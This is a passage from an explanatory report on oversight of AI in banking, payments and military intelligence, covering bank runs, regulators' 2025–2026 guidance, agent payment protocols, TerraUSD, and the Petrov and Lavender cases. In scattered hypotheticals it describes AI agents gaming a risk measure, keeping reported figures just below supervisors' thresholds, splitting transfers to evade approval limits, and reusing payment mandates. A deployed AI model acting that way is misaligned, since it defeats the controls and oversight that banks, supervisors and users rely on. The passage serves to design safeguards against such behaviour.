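The economists Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI is likely to make financial crises faster and more severe. In a crisis, a bank or investor must choose whether to stay or get out, and those who get out first lose least. AI systems can make that choice long before a committee could meet.

A bank run can happen even when nobody is mistaken. Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It has $20 million in cash, and loans that will bring in $90 million over the coming years but would fetch only $60 million if sold today. The bank is sound, but if all the depositors want their money now, it can pay them only $80 million. A depositor who expects the others to withdraw should therefore withdraw too, and so should an AI agent that manages a company's cash. Human depositors already move fast. Customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew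 $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and the authorities closed the bank the next day. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* reports that Senator Ruben Gallego has warned of AI agents that search for risk and set off a run.

The opposing argument is that AI could calm markets. Some panics happen because depositors know that a few banks have bad loans but cannot tell which, and so withdraw from all of them. A system that reads the accounts properly might take money only from the weak ones. Systems that differ from one another would also be less likely to sell at the same moment. If *n* traders each have typical swings of size *σ*, and any two of them are correlated by *ρ*, their combined swing is

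*σ* · √(*n* · (1 + (*n* − 1)·*ρ*))

For 100 independent traders this is 10*σ*. A correlation of only 0.25 raises it to about 51*σ*. Gong therefore argues that the effect on the financial system depends less on how intelligent the models are than on how varied they are, how closely they are connected and how well supervisors can see them. His market model is simplified, and he says that his data do not validate it as a whole. He also cites older research in which markets of varied traders still produce bubbles and crashes.

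Better information helps with the panic over unidentified bad loans, but not with the run on the sound bank in the example, where each depositor fears that the others will withdraw. A well-informed fund can steady a falling market only by buying, and its risk limits are most likely to prevent that when prices are falling. Authorities therefore have good reason to prepare for faster crises, even if AI also prevents some slower ones.

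### Loans, fraud alerts and a bank's own risk

A lender cannot see whether the applicants its AI system refused would have repaid, but it can gather evidence by lending to a random sample of those the system would refuse. Suppose a loan earns $800 if the customer repays and loses $6,000 if not. The lender breaks even when the chance of default is 800/6,800, or about 12%. If it lends to 100 randomly chosen applicants whose chance of default the system estimates at 15%, it should expect to lose about $22,000 if that estimate is right. The repayment records then give it evidence of whether such applicants default at that rate or the system has been refusing good customers.

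Lenders in the US must give specific reasons for refusing credit. A language model can easily produce reasons, but they may have had nothing to do with the decision. If the stated reason is the applicant's debts, an auditor can halve the debts in a copy of the file and run it again. If the decision stays the same for most such applicants, the explanations are unreliable. The EU AI Act treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, so its oversight duties will cover them too.

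A payment wrongly held for suspected fraud can make someone miss their rent, but the bank can lift the hold within the hour. Money released to a thief may never be recovered. A bank could therefore sensibly let an agent place holds by itself, if customers can reach a person quickly, but require approval to release large sums.

Inside a bank, the danger is that a trading agent will satisfy the risk measure while still taking large risks, a form of specification gaming. Suppose the agent may pursue any strategy that has not lost money in the past 12 months. It could sell insurance against market crashes, which earns $1 million in an ordinary month and loses $200 million in a crash that comes about once in ten years. Over 120 months with one crash, the bank loses $81 million. But the chance of a year without a crash is about 90%, so in most years the strategy appears to carry no risk. A bank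 should keep the system that measures risk separate from the one that trades, and have people invent bad years that are not in the data to test strategies against.

### What regulators said in 2025 and 2026

By 2025, international bodies had warned that AI systems in different firms might behave alike and depend on the same outside suppliers, as Gong recounts. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities, issued a consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026). TechCentral reports that the draft proposed limits on what agents may do and human approval for high-risk actions, such as transactions above a threshold. A bank that adopts such a threshold should apply it to the total over a period, because an agent that needs approval for a $5 million transfer could otherwise make fifty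 transfers of $100,000 without approval. Each of Knight's child orders was also small.

The draft also suggested that firms could adapt their staff controls and treat agents as "synthetic employees". The final report in October dropped the phrase and warned that "AI agents do not reason like humans", according to PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026). The FSB was right to drop it, because many agents can misread an instruction in the same way at the same time, which is unlikely with a hundred human employees. The final report contains 12 non-binding practices and adds that not adopting AI also carries risks for firms, such as a weaker ability to detect cyberattacks.

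In August, Andrew Bailey, chair of the FSB and governor of the Bank of England, warned G20 governments that markets were vulnerable to a disorderly fall and that the most advanced AI models added to the risks (Bailey, 2026, *FSB Chair’s letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors*). He called cyberattacks using these models the "most immediate concern" and asked firms to prepare for several of them to be disrupted at once, according to Martin (2026), *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. The Bank of England and the European Central Bank have since pressed banks for better recovery plans, according to *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), a Reuters story based on unnamed sources. It also says US regulators have asked banks what limits they place on agents, whether they can audit an agent's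 decisions and how they would shut one down.

US model-risk guidance, which tells banks how to build, test and monitor the models they rely on, does not cover generative AI or agents. Three agencies replaced the 2011 version in April 2026. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin from the regulator of national banks, excludes both technologies as "novel and rapidly evolving" and promises a request for information about them. It also states that banks will face no supervisory criticism for ignoring the guidance. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, confirmed the gap in May and said she expected other risk-management practices to fill it, according to Law360's *OCC Says AI Presents A Double-Edged Sword To Banks*. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell also notes that the general duty to manage risk still applies. A contributor to American Banker's *Regulators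 guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* complained that bankers had to work out for themselves what that duty means for agents.

The guidance would not have covered Knight's router either, even at a bank, because it excludes rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. Whether a program counts as a "model" does not reliably indicate how much damage it can do.

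The OCC filled part of the gap on 4 November with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The OCC uses the term for what US law has called artificial intelligence, including today's chatbots and agents. The framework calls for stricter controls when a system is more autonomous or its failure would do more harm. In its example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four tiers, from tools under human control with no exposed customer data to highly autonomous systems that could affect customers or the bank's finances.

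Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) explains that examiners are to consider whether the people overseeing an agent have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. This is close to the distinction between formal and actual control. Under the framework, testing a system once may also not be enough if its supplier keeps updating it. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* adds that banks should keep enough records to reconstruct an agent's significant actions, and be able to suspend the agent and reverse the harm.

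These are sensible questions, but the framework creates no new requirements, so its effect depends on what examiners do when a bank answers badly. FedScoop reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has urged the agencies to withdraw other policy changes that she says weaken examiners' enforcement powers. Even a binding rule may not prevent a failure, since the market access rule had applied to Knight for more than a year when the router failed.

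### When a supervisor's AI faces the banks' AI

A supervisor could use AI to read every bank's reports each night and flag those in trouble. Suppose it monitors 4,000 banks, ten of which will fail this year. It flags nine of the ten, along with 2% of the sound banks, or about 80. Only about one flag in ten is then correct. A flag therefore justifies sending an examiner but not restricting the bank automatically, since news of the restriction could start a run on a sound institution.

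The banks' systems would also adapt to supervision. A bank that files reports every month learns which figures attract attention, and an AI system told to keep regulatory costs down may find ways to keep those figures just below the level that prompts scrutiny. Supervisors can make this harder by changing their tests, examining some banks at random, and collecting raw transaction records as well as the summaries that a bank's own AI prepares.

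The hardest case comes in a crisis, when the banks' agents may be withdrawing money from one another by the minute and the authority has to decide whether to lend. Lending stops a run on a sound bank, but taxpayers can lose money if the bank turns out to be insolvent. In the US, emergency lending to firms that are not banks normally needs five Federal Reserve governors' votes and the Treasury secretary's approval. These officials cannot meet, read the evidence and decide in 60 seconds, and approving an AI system's recommendation that quickly would give them only formal control.

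Officials can make part of the decision in advance. Suppose they approve a $5 billion facility that lends sound banks $80 for every $100 of collateral, meaning assets the lender keeps if the borrower fails. An AI system could value the collateral and pay out loans within those terms. If it lent the full $5 billion, but every $100 of collateral was worth only $70 and every borrower failed, the public would lose $625 million. Officials can decide before any crisis whether they accept that possible loss.

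The banks' agents would have a strong incentive to find and offer the assets that the authority's system overvalues, so officials should plan for a result near the worst case. A cap for each bank, an interest rate above the normal market rate and human valuation of a sample would all help. The people named in law must make a new decision before any money beyond the approved sum is committed. Halting trading or closing a bank overnight can give them the hours they need. The AI system may carry out commitments of public money but should have no authority to make them.

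### Oversight for each use

A reasonable minimum for the four uses would be:

| Delegation level | Trading | Credit and customer decisions | A bank's own risk management | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advises | Traders can see the data behind a proposal | Staff record their own view first | Risk staff compare its warnings with a separate measure | Examiners check raw records as well as flags |
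| Acts after approval | A trader approves the purpose and total size, since nobody can approve each order | A named officer approves each refusal, with time to read the file | Someone outside the trading desk approves any higher limit | Officials approve each inspection, restriction or loan |
| Acts under supervision, with a veto | A separate limiter, a kill switch and a trader ready to take over positions | Fraud holds, with a person whom customers can reach the same day | The system may stop new risk-taking, but not force sales | Routine requests for data |
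| Acts unsupervised | Only execution within firm-wide limits on position, price and order rate | Only approvals under clear rules, with random audits | Only fixed limits, enforced by simple software | Only loans on terms and up to a total that officials have already approved |

The ban on forced sales is based on the case of the leveraged funds, where automatic orders to cut risk drive the price down. No bank can test for that spiral alone, because it depends on what the others do. Exchanges and supervisors would have to run the test, with several firms' agents in one simulated market. The officials who hold emergency powers would also take part, making decisions at the speed they can manage in practice.

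## Payments and digital currencies

The kind of money used largely determines whether anyone can reverse a bad payment. This matters more when an AI system sends the money, because it can repeat an error many times before a person checks the account.

### Four forms of digital money

Most digital money is bank deposits, which are a bank's promise to pay its customer on demand. A stablecoin is a digital token meant to keep a fixed price, usually one dollar, and in most cases a private company promises to redeem it. A central bank digital currency (CBDC) is a direct claim on the central bank, like a banknote in electronic form. A cryptocurrency such as bitcoin has no issuer. A network of computers keeps a shared record of who owns what, called a blockchain, and software creates new coins under fixed rules. Stablecoins usually run on blockchains too.

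| Form | Issuer | Who can reverse a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Bank deposit | A commercial bank | Banks and card networks can reverse a card payment; after a wire transfer, the payer usually depends on the recipient to return the money |
| Stablecoin | Usually a private company | Normally nobody, though many issuers can freeze coins |
| CBDC | The central bank | Whoever the law and the design allow |
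| Cryptocurrency | Nobody | Nobody, unless most of the network agrees to rewrite the record |

Settlement finality is the point after which a payment stands even if the payer made a mistake or goes bankrupt. A court may still order the recipient to pay the money back, but the payer has to find the recipient first. Finality lets a bank that has received $10 million safely pay it on. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) lists legal finality among the conditions for letting AI agents coordinate large settlements between institutions.

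Finality also makes an agent's errors costlier. If *ε* is the share of payments that are wrong, *V* the total value of the payments and *r* the share of lost money that the payer recovers, then

expected loss = *ε* · *V* · (1 − *r*)

Suppose an agent makes 10,000 payments of $50 and gets one in 500 wrong, for a total of $1,000 in mistaken payments. If the user recovers 80% of that through card disputes, the errors cost the user $200. If the payments were final and the user recovers only 10%, the same errors cost $900. With card disputes, the merchant often bears the recovered loss and charges higher prices as a result.

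An AI system can spend money on a user's behalf, manage the cash a bank needs to make its payments, or govern a currency by setting its supply, reserves and rules. A spending error mostly hurts one user, while an error in governing a currency can hurt everyone who holds it.

### How an agent proves that it may spend

Online payment systems assume that a person clicks "buy". Google introduced the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, in 2025 for purchases in which an agent does so instead. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out how a user can authorise a purchase in advance. For a pair of running shoes, it would work like this:

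1. The user asks for road-running shoes in a given size for at most $120. The agent drafts two "open mandates", one for the order and one for the payment, which contain these limits.
2. A separate consent screen, which no language model may run, shows the user the mandates to approve. They also carry an expiry time and a cryptographic key that ties them to this agent.
3. The agent finds a pair for $110, and the merchant sends it a signed description of the order.
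4. The agent signs two "closed mandates" for that exact order.
5. The company that holds the user's payment details checks the payment against the limits and releases a payment credential. The merchant checks the order in the same way.
6. The merchant's payment processor confirms that the credential is for this order and takes the money. The merchant and the processor issue signed receipts.

Both checks against the limits have to run in ordinary code, even if the company uses a language model for other tasks. This makes them similar to an independent limiter, because persuading the agent to overspend does not change the limit. AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker.

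The rule that an agent must not present a used mandate again, unless the first attempt was rejected, still depends on the agent's compliance. An agent that broke it could buy several pairs of shoes with one authorisation, so the company that holds the payment details should also keep its own count of how often each mandate has been used.

AP2's records can help to establish who made a mistake, but the protocol leaves the resolution of disputes to others. A fair division of losses might be:

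| What went wrong | What the records show | Who should bear the loss |
|---|---|---|
| The agent paid $150 | The payment broke a signed limit | The company that should have blocked it |
| The merchant sent the wrong shoes | The order was correct | The merchant |
| The agent bought trail shoes, and the mandate said only "running shoes" | Every check passed | The agent's supplier, up to an agreed sum |

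Under existing rules, the user would probably bear the last loss unless the merchant accepted a return. US law limits what consumers lose to unauthorised card payments, but protects people much less if they let someone else use their account. It is unclear how far that applies to software. The supplier can reduce such errors more easily than the user can, and making it pay for small ones would give it a reason to do so. The user approved the vague mandate, but the agent wrote it, and people are poor at spotting mistakes in work that looks fine.

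Some agents pay from a wallet instead. A protocol called x402 lets them pay in stablecoins for each web request, such as a database query. Such an agent can spend whatever its owner has put in the wallet, sometimes subject to further rules (Xiang et al., 2026, *AgentBank*). The balance is a crude cap on spending, but it holds even if every other check fails. An owner who puts $1,000 in each of 50 wallets ties up $50,000, but can lose at most $1,000 to a fault in one agent.

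Xiang et al. consider this fragmentation a drawback. A shared pool of $10,000 might cover the same spending, but one faulty agent could empty it, so an owner who pools the money needs a separate spending limit for each agent.

### Managing a bank's cash

Banks settle large payments with one another through real-time gross settlement systems, in which each payment goes through individually and in full in central bank money. A bank's cash manager has to have enough of this money, called liquidity, at the right moment. Holding too much is expensive because the bank has to pledge assets to get it, but holding too little delays payments.

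Aldasoro and Desai (2025) tested whether a general-purpose language model could manage cash in a payment system. In *AI agents for cash management in payment systems*, a working paper published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, they gave OpenAI's o3 model three hypothetical decisions, ten times each.

| Situation | Usual answer | Runs with that answer |
|---|---|---|
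| The bank has $10 and two $1 payments waiting; an urgent $10 payment may come next | Delay both | 10 of 10 |
| The bank has $10 and payments of $1 and $2 waiting; there is a 90% chance of receiving $2 now and a 50% chance of an urgent $10 payment next | Send only the $1 | 9 of 10 |
| The bank must choose how much liquidity to buy before three periods of uncertain payments | Buy $5 | 8 of 10 |

Aldasoro and Desai conclude that banks could automate routine cash management with such models. But a consistent answer can still be wrong. In the first situation, the model gave the same answer in all ten runs even when they cut the chance of the urgent payment to 0.5%. Suppose that delay costs *c* per dollar for the small payments and *u* per dollar for the urgent one, and that *p* is the chance that the urgent payment arrives. Delaying the small payments is worthwhile if

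10·*p*·*u* > 2·*c*, so *u*/*c* > 0.2/*p*

This holds at a 50% chance if urgent delays cost more than 0.4 times as much per dollar as ordinary ones, but at a 0.5% chance they would have to cost more than 40 times as much. The prompt didn't include these costs, so the model may have defaulted to caution instead of weighing the risks.

The answer to the second situation is hard to defend. Whether the bank has sent the $1 or the $2 payment, it can cover the urgent payment if the incoming $2 arrives and will fall short if it doesn't. Sending the larger payment would have settled twice as much with the same chance of a shortfall, although the shortfall would have been $1 larger. Aldasoro and Desai also call the choice not fully optimal.

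In the third situation, the model chose well but got the risk badly wrong. A $5 payment is due in the first period, and there is a 90% chance of an urgent $10 payment in the second. The bank has a 99% chance of receiving $5 in each of these periods. If it starts with $5, it needs both receipts to cover the urgent payment. Assuming that the receipts are independent, the chance of a shortfall is

0.9 × (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 1.8%

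The model estimated the risk of having to borrow at 0.045%, about 40 times too low. Buying $5 was still sensible, because another $5 would have cost 7.5 cents and, at most plausible borrowing rates, prevented an expected loss of less than a cent. With a larger penalty for falling short, the same mistake could have led to a bad decision. A bank should therefore have ordinary software calculate the probabilities and use the language model for tasks such as reading a client's message about a late payment.

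Aldasoro and Desai also had a newer OpenAI system fill in an online form by itself. Some questions described suspicious instructions, such as several $50 million transfers from a client who usually sent between $1 million and $5 million. The agent tended to ask for human help. This is encouraging, but the multiple-choice answers included verifying or flagging a payment, a prompt the agent would not get in a live payment queue. In the journal version of the paper, Aldasoro and Desai ask more cautiously whether AI models can "assist" with these tasks.

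The experiments had only one agent and no other banks that could react to it. Suppose bank A owes $10 million to B, B owes the same to C, and C owes the same to A. Each has $10 million but holds it back in case something urgent comes up, so nobody gets paid. If A paid first, the same $10 million would go round the circle and return to A. The caution that looked prudent in the first test would cause this gridlock if every bank's agent shared it. *A competitive multi-agent model of interbank payment systems* (2007) cites earlier work which found that, when liquidity is low, settlement at one bank depends on the others and becomes largely unpredictable. Central banks should test how agents behave together when liquidity is low before they let banks use them for live payments.

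### What happened to TerraUSD

TerraUSD was a stablecoin whose price depended on automatic rules instead of a full reserve of dollars. It shows what can happen when software controls a currency, although it used no AI. Anyone could exchange one TerraUSD for a dollar's worth of a second token, Luna, which the software created on the spot. If TerraUSD fell to 98 cents, traders could buy it, exchange it for Luna, sell the Luna for a dollar and keep two cents. Their purchases were supposed to push the price back up.

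This worked only while people wanted to buy Luna. When Luna trades at $80, redeeming $1 billion of TerraUSD creates 12.5 million new Luna. At $1 it creates 1 billion, and at one cent it creates 100 billion. Each wave of redemptions pushes the price of Luna down, so the next wave creates more Luna per dollar redeemed.

In early May 2022, about $18 billion of TerraUSD was in circulation, most of it in a lending scheme called Anchor that paid close to 20% interest. Large holders began to withdraw on 7 May, and TerraUSD slipped below a dollar. Within a week, the number of Luna tokens rose from about 350 million to 6.5 trillion, and both TerraUSD and Luna lost almost all their value.

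The safeguards failed in different ways. The software allowed only about $293 million of redemptions a day at close to full value, so redeeming every TerraUSD would have taken two months. Holders who could not wait sold on exchanges at whatever price they could get. Do Kwon, who co-founded the company behind TerraUSD, then backed a proposal to raise the limit to about $1.2 billion a day, which would have created new Luna even faster. A foundation sold most of its reserve of roughly 80,000 bitcoins without restoring the price. The operators of the blockchain halted it on 12 May, after most of the damage was done.

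An earlier recovery had been misleading evidence that TerraUSD's automatic rules worked. When the price slipped below a dollar in May 2021 and then recovered, Kwon credited the algorithm. US prosecutors said that he had secretly arranged for a trading firm to buy TerraUSD and push its price back up. Kwon pleaded guilty to fraud in 2025.

Somebody with discretion could have helped most before the run, by cutting the interest rate, slowing the growth of TerraUSD or requiring real reserves. During the run, they could have stopped redemptions and shared out the bitcoins equally. The bitcoins were worth about $2.5 billion, enough to pay holders about 14 cents on the dollar. That would have been fairer than paying whoever got out first, but holders would still have lost about 86 cents on the dollar, which no decision-maker, however intelligent, could have recovered.

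The people running TerraUSD had some discretion and had access to outside critics' warnings, but they profited from its growth. An AI system with the same goal could have made the same choices, so a currency needs an authority with a duty to the people who hold it.

### Fixed rules and discretion in stablecoin law

The U.S. *GENIUS Act* (2025) requires issuers of payment stablecoins to hold at least a dollar in safe reserves, such as bank deposits and short-term government debt, for each dollar of coins. A payment stablecoin is one that its issuer must redeem for a fixed amount of ordinary money. TerraUSD was redeemable only for the cryptocurrency Luna, so a similar coin would probably fall outside this definition and escape the reserve requirement. The CLARITY Act, a broader bill on digital asset markets, failed to advance in the Senate on 15 September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Blockchain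 And Digital Assets News And Trends* (2026).

The OCC issued its final rule under the GENIUS Act on 21 October 2026. Issuers must fully back their stablecoins at all times, redeem them within two business days, and disclose that they are not legal tender, deposits or federally insured, according to Jones Day's *OCC Finalizes Stablecoin Framework Under The GENIUS Act* (2026). From 18 January 2027, nobody may issue a payment stablecoin in the US without federal or state authorisation. Trading platforms and other service providers have until 18 July 2028 to stop dealing in non-compliant coins, according to Legal 500's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rules For Stablecoin Issuers* (2026). Much of the other agencies' work is still at the proposal stage, according to Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026).

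The OCC had to choose between an automatic safeguard and human discretion when writing the rule. It had proposed giving issuers seven days to redeem coins whenever requests exceeded 10% of the coins outstanding within 24 hours. Commenters objected that an automatic extension could add to market stress, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Final GENIUS Act Rule*. If a coin has $10 billion outstanding and holders have asked to redeem $900 million within a day, everyone else has a reason to redeem before another $100 million in requests triggers the delay. AI agents monitoring the total could submit redemption requests within seconds.

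The final rule instead requires the issuer to notify the OCC within 24 hours and request any extension, which the OCC can grant at its discretion (Arnold & Porter, *Implementing The GENIUS Act*, 2026). This suits human oversight because officials have up to two business days to decide, even if the redemption requests all arrive within a minute. The issuer would still have to sell other assets to pay out $1 billion, because the 5% of reserves it must keep immediately available comes to only $500 million in this example.

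The European Union has regulated stablecoins since June 2024 under its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation. Coins tied to a single official currency must be redeemable at face value at any time.

### Whether a central bank may delegate its powers

Central banks can delegate carrying out monetary policy much more easily than setting it. The Federal Reserve Act lets the Federal Reserve Board delegate many functions to its staff, administrative law judges or the regional Reserve Banks, but not rulemaking or functions that mainly concern monetary and credit policy. The committee that sets interest rates has the New York Fed trade on its behalf, within written instructions. An AI system could plausibly carry out some of these trades, but the Act does not list software among those to whom the Board may delegate its powers.

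The European Central Bank (ECB) faces a similar limit. Its Governing Council sets monetary policy and may delegate certain powers to its Executive Board. Since the *Meroni* judgment of 1958, EU law has allowed institutions to give outside bodies clearly defined executive powers, but not broad discretion over policy. Under this limit, an AI system might be allowed to check whether reserves met a written standard, but it could not decide how much money to create.

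A stablecoin company has more freedom, but it cannot transfer its legal responsibility to an AI system. Under the GENIUS Act, only a permitted issuer may issue payment stablecoins in the US, and the Act's definition of a person covers individuals and organisations but does not mention software. The company could let an AI system manage the reserves, but it would still be responsible for any shortfall.

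The digital euro shows why elected representatives need to settle a currency's rules. The European Parliament voted on 9 July 2026 to open negotiations with the other EU institutions, according to trend.at's *EU-Parlament für Verhandlungen über digitalen Euro bereit* (2026). Daily Sabah's opinion article *Digital Euro* reports that the vote was 416 to 169 and that a pilot is planned for 2027. The talks were still under way on 10 November, when Piero Cipollone of the ECB's Executive Board urged negotiators to finish by the end of the year. He said the ECB could set a date for the first issue only after the law was adopted, according to Alto Adige's *Cipollone, 'fondamentale concludere negoziati per euro digitale entro l'anno'*.

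Europe is debating how many digital euros each person may hold. If the limit were €3,000 and 100 million people moved that much out of their bank accounts, banks would lose €300 billion of deposits. A lower limit would protect banks but let people hold less public money, which isn't lost if a bank fails. An AI system can estimate the effects of a limit, but choosing between these interests requires a public mandate.

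### Oversight for each kind of control

The safeguards should depend on who bears the loss and whether anyone can reverse it:

| Kind of control | What the AI system may do alone | What people must decide | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending for a user | Buy within signed limits, from a balance the user can afford to lose | Larger payments and higher limits | The user cancels the agent's authority and pays directly |
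| Managing liquidity | Reorder and hold non-urgent payments until a deadline | Whether to release unusual or very large payments, and how much reserve to keep | A cash manager runs the queue by hand |
| Governing a currency | Forecast demand, monitor reserves and trade within written limits | Supply, reserve rules and redemption delays, under a public mandate | Issuance stops until officials decide |

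A delay on large transfers gives people time to intervene before a payment becomes final. A wallet could hold any transfer above $10,000 for 24 hours and notify the owner through a channel the agent does not control. Exempting regular suppliers would avoid delaying routine payments, but adding a supplier to the exempt list should also take 24 hours. Otherwise, the agent could add a thief's account and pay it at once.

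Requiring signatures from several key-holders protects the power to create coins or move reserves. If three of five people must sign, and each person's key has an independent 1% chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that thieves get at least three keys is about one in 100,000. If each person is unreachable a tenth of the time, at least three will be available more than 99% of the time. But the signatures add little protection if all five people rely on the same AI system's summary of what they are signing. At least one of them should check the transaction against records that the system did not produce.

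An issuer that can freeze stablecoins may be able to stop a thief from spending them, but it could also cut off a political opponent or an innocent customer. The GENIUS Act defines a lawful order to freeze, seize or destroy stablecoins as one that identifies the coins or accounts with reasonable particularity and is open to review or appeal. Such an order may come too late, because a thief can move stolen coins within minutes. An AI system could therefore hold a particular transfer for up to 24 hours. The hold would end automatically unless a named person extended it on legal grounds. The AI system should never be able to destroy coins or renew its own holds. The issuer should tell the customer about each hold, offer a quick appeal to a person, and publish how many holds turned out to be mistaken.

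## Military intelligence

Military intelligence is the work of finding out what an enemy has, where it is and what it is likely to do. A mistaken report hurts nobody until a commander acts on it, but an army cannot undo the bombing of the wrong house, whereas a stablecoin issuer that freezes the wrong customer's coins can release them the next day. Secrecy can also keep outsiders from learning that the report was wrong or that an AI system helped to write it.

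### The five steps of the intelligence cycle

Intelligence services divide their work into five steps, known as the intelligence cycle. Suppose a commander wants to know whether an enemy has moved missiles to a border region. The service first decides which satellites, drones or spies to use (tasking), then gathers pictures and intercepted messages (collection). It makes this material usable, for example by translating the messages and marking the vehicles in each picture (processing). Finally, it assesses whether the missiles have moved (analysis) and sends the answer to the commander (dissemination).

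| Step | What AI can do in 2026 | What a serious error does |
|---|---|---|
| Tasking | Alert staff, or redirect a sensor, when data match a rule that a user has set | Satellites watch the wrong valley |
| Collection | Combine images from several satellite fleets | The service misses a movement |
| Processing | Detect vehicles, ships and changes on the ground; transcribe and translate | An analyst sees a lorry labelled as a missile launcher |
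| Analysis | Search and summarise reports; suggest possible targets | A wrong conclusion looks well supported |
| Dissemination | Draft short briefs | A commander reads a guess as a fact |

AI is best suited to processing intelligence, because satellites record far more than analysts can view. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) buys much of this work from companies. Vantor combines its own satellite images with other companies' optical and radar images to detect changes in the landscape, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Vantor Lands NGA Luno B Contract for AI Change Detection*. Defense Daily's *NGA Awards Planet $22M Luno B Option For Maritime Domain Awareness* reports that Planet Labs has a $22 million contract option that includes automatically detecting ships that transfer cargo to each other at sea. In July 2026, the agency asked companies for AI that could detect changes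 worldwide, to support its basic geographic data (Vance, 2026, *NGA Launches CSO Seeking AI-Powered Global Foundation GEOINT Change Detection Solutions*).

Other products span several steps. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes MetaConstellation, a product from the US company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radar, acoustic sensors, ship transponders and social media. Its models identify vehicles in images and names or locations in text, and users can query the system in ordinary language. Part of this description rests on Palantir's own claims, and Wood and colleagues complain that journalists often repeat the company's marketing without scrutiny.

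The Pentagon's main platform for organising intelligence is Maven Smart System, which Palantir also runs. It grew out of Project Maven, which began in 2017 by labelling objects in drone video. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a republished BBC report, describes how officials used Maven to find satellite images and drone footage, then fed the data into Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. They also used the technology to compile one-page briefs for their superiors. By September 2026, Maven also supported logistics, readiness and budgeting, according to Edwards (2026) in *Cameron Stanley*.

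These are advisory uses, and access elsewhere in the department was more limited. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an official said that GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's general AI platform, would not let them build agents or connect it to their inbox. The official said they could do four hours of government work in 20 minutes at home with a commercial model.

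### Where analysis turns into targeting

Small changes of wording can turn analysis into targeting. "There is probably a launcher in this barn" is analysis. "This barn is a military target" adds a legal judgement, and putting the barn on a list for tonight's aircraft is target nomination. A general AI system could produce all three from one image within seconds. Its delegation level would still be advice, because an officer orders the strike, but an officer who sees only the list would not know that the launcher's presence is uncertain.

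An independent limiter helps less here than at a pumping station. It could block strikes on a list of hospitals and schools, if somebody keeps the list up to date, but it cannot determine whether a barn is a lawful target. An army should therefore limit the AI system to reporting what it detected and its confidence level. An officer who can open the original image should make the legal judgement.

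### Why most alarms about rare threats are false

Suppose a detector examines a million images, ten of which show a real threat. It detects 99% of the real threats and raises a false alarm on 0.1% of the harmless images. It will flag about ten real threats and 1,000 harmless images, so about one alert in a hundred is correct. At ten minutes per alert, an analyst needs about 168 hours to review them all.

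The general rule is

odds after an alert = odds before × (detection rate / false-alarm rate)

The detector multiplies the odds of a real threat by 990, but that only raises them from one in 100,000 to about one in 100. Face recognition has the same problem. The company Clearview AI claims to hold 2 billion images from Russian social media and has offered its services to Ukraine, though Wood and colleagues consider its reliability unclear. If such a system wrongly matched one image in a million, a search for one soldier would return about 2,000 wrong matches.

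Adding a different kind of sensor makes the alerts much more accurate. Suppose a radar with the same error rates examines all 1,010 flagged places, and its errors are independent of the camera's. It confirms nearly all the real threats and only one of the false ones, so about 91% of the confirmed alerts are correct. However, the army now misses 2% of real threats instead of 1%.

The two sensors have to fail for different reasons. If 50 of the camera's false alarms come from metal decoys that also trigger the radar, about 51 false alerts remain and only one in six confirmed alerts is real. Two AI models that read the same photograph are a poor substitute for two sensors, because the same misleading detail can cause both to make a mistake.

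### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to decide what to tell his superiors. He reported a false alarm. He thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile exhaust.

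The same satellite system had reported all five launches, so a single cause could explain them all, which makes the five reports less convincing than they seem. The radar was a better check because it would have detected the missiles themselves, and reflected sunlight does not trigger it. But it was slower, because a missile takes about half an hour to cross between the two countries and ground radar cannot detect it until it rises above the horizon, perhaps 15 minutes before impact.

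An AI system might have calculated the probability of a rare event better than a frightened officer. But Petrov's most useful evidence was his idea of what a real attack would look like, which was not in the satellite data, and a system rewarded for passing on warnings quickly could have ignored it. A warning system should not recommend a nuclear response until a different kind of sensor confirms the attack. A government can realistically wait for confirmation only if its weapons can survive a first strike, so hard-to-find submarines do more to make this rule workable than faster AI would.

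### Lavender and twenty seconds of review

In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender to choose people to bomb in Gaza. Lavender was a narrow system that rated how likely residents were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him that it had marked up to 37,000 people early in the war, and that the army let officers adopt its lists after a check of several hundred cases found it about 90% accurate. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly confirming that the target was a man.

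The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would comply with international law. Outsiders cannot settle the disagreement, because the records are secret.

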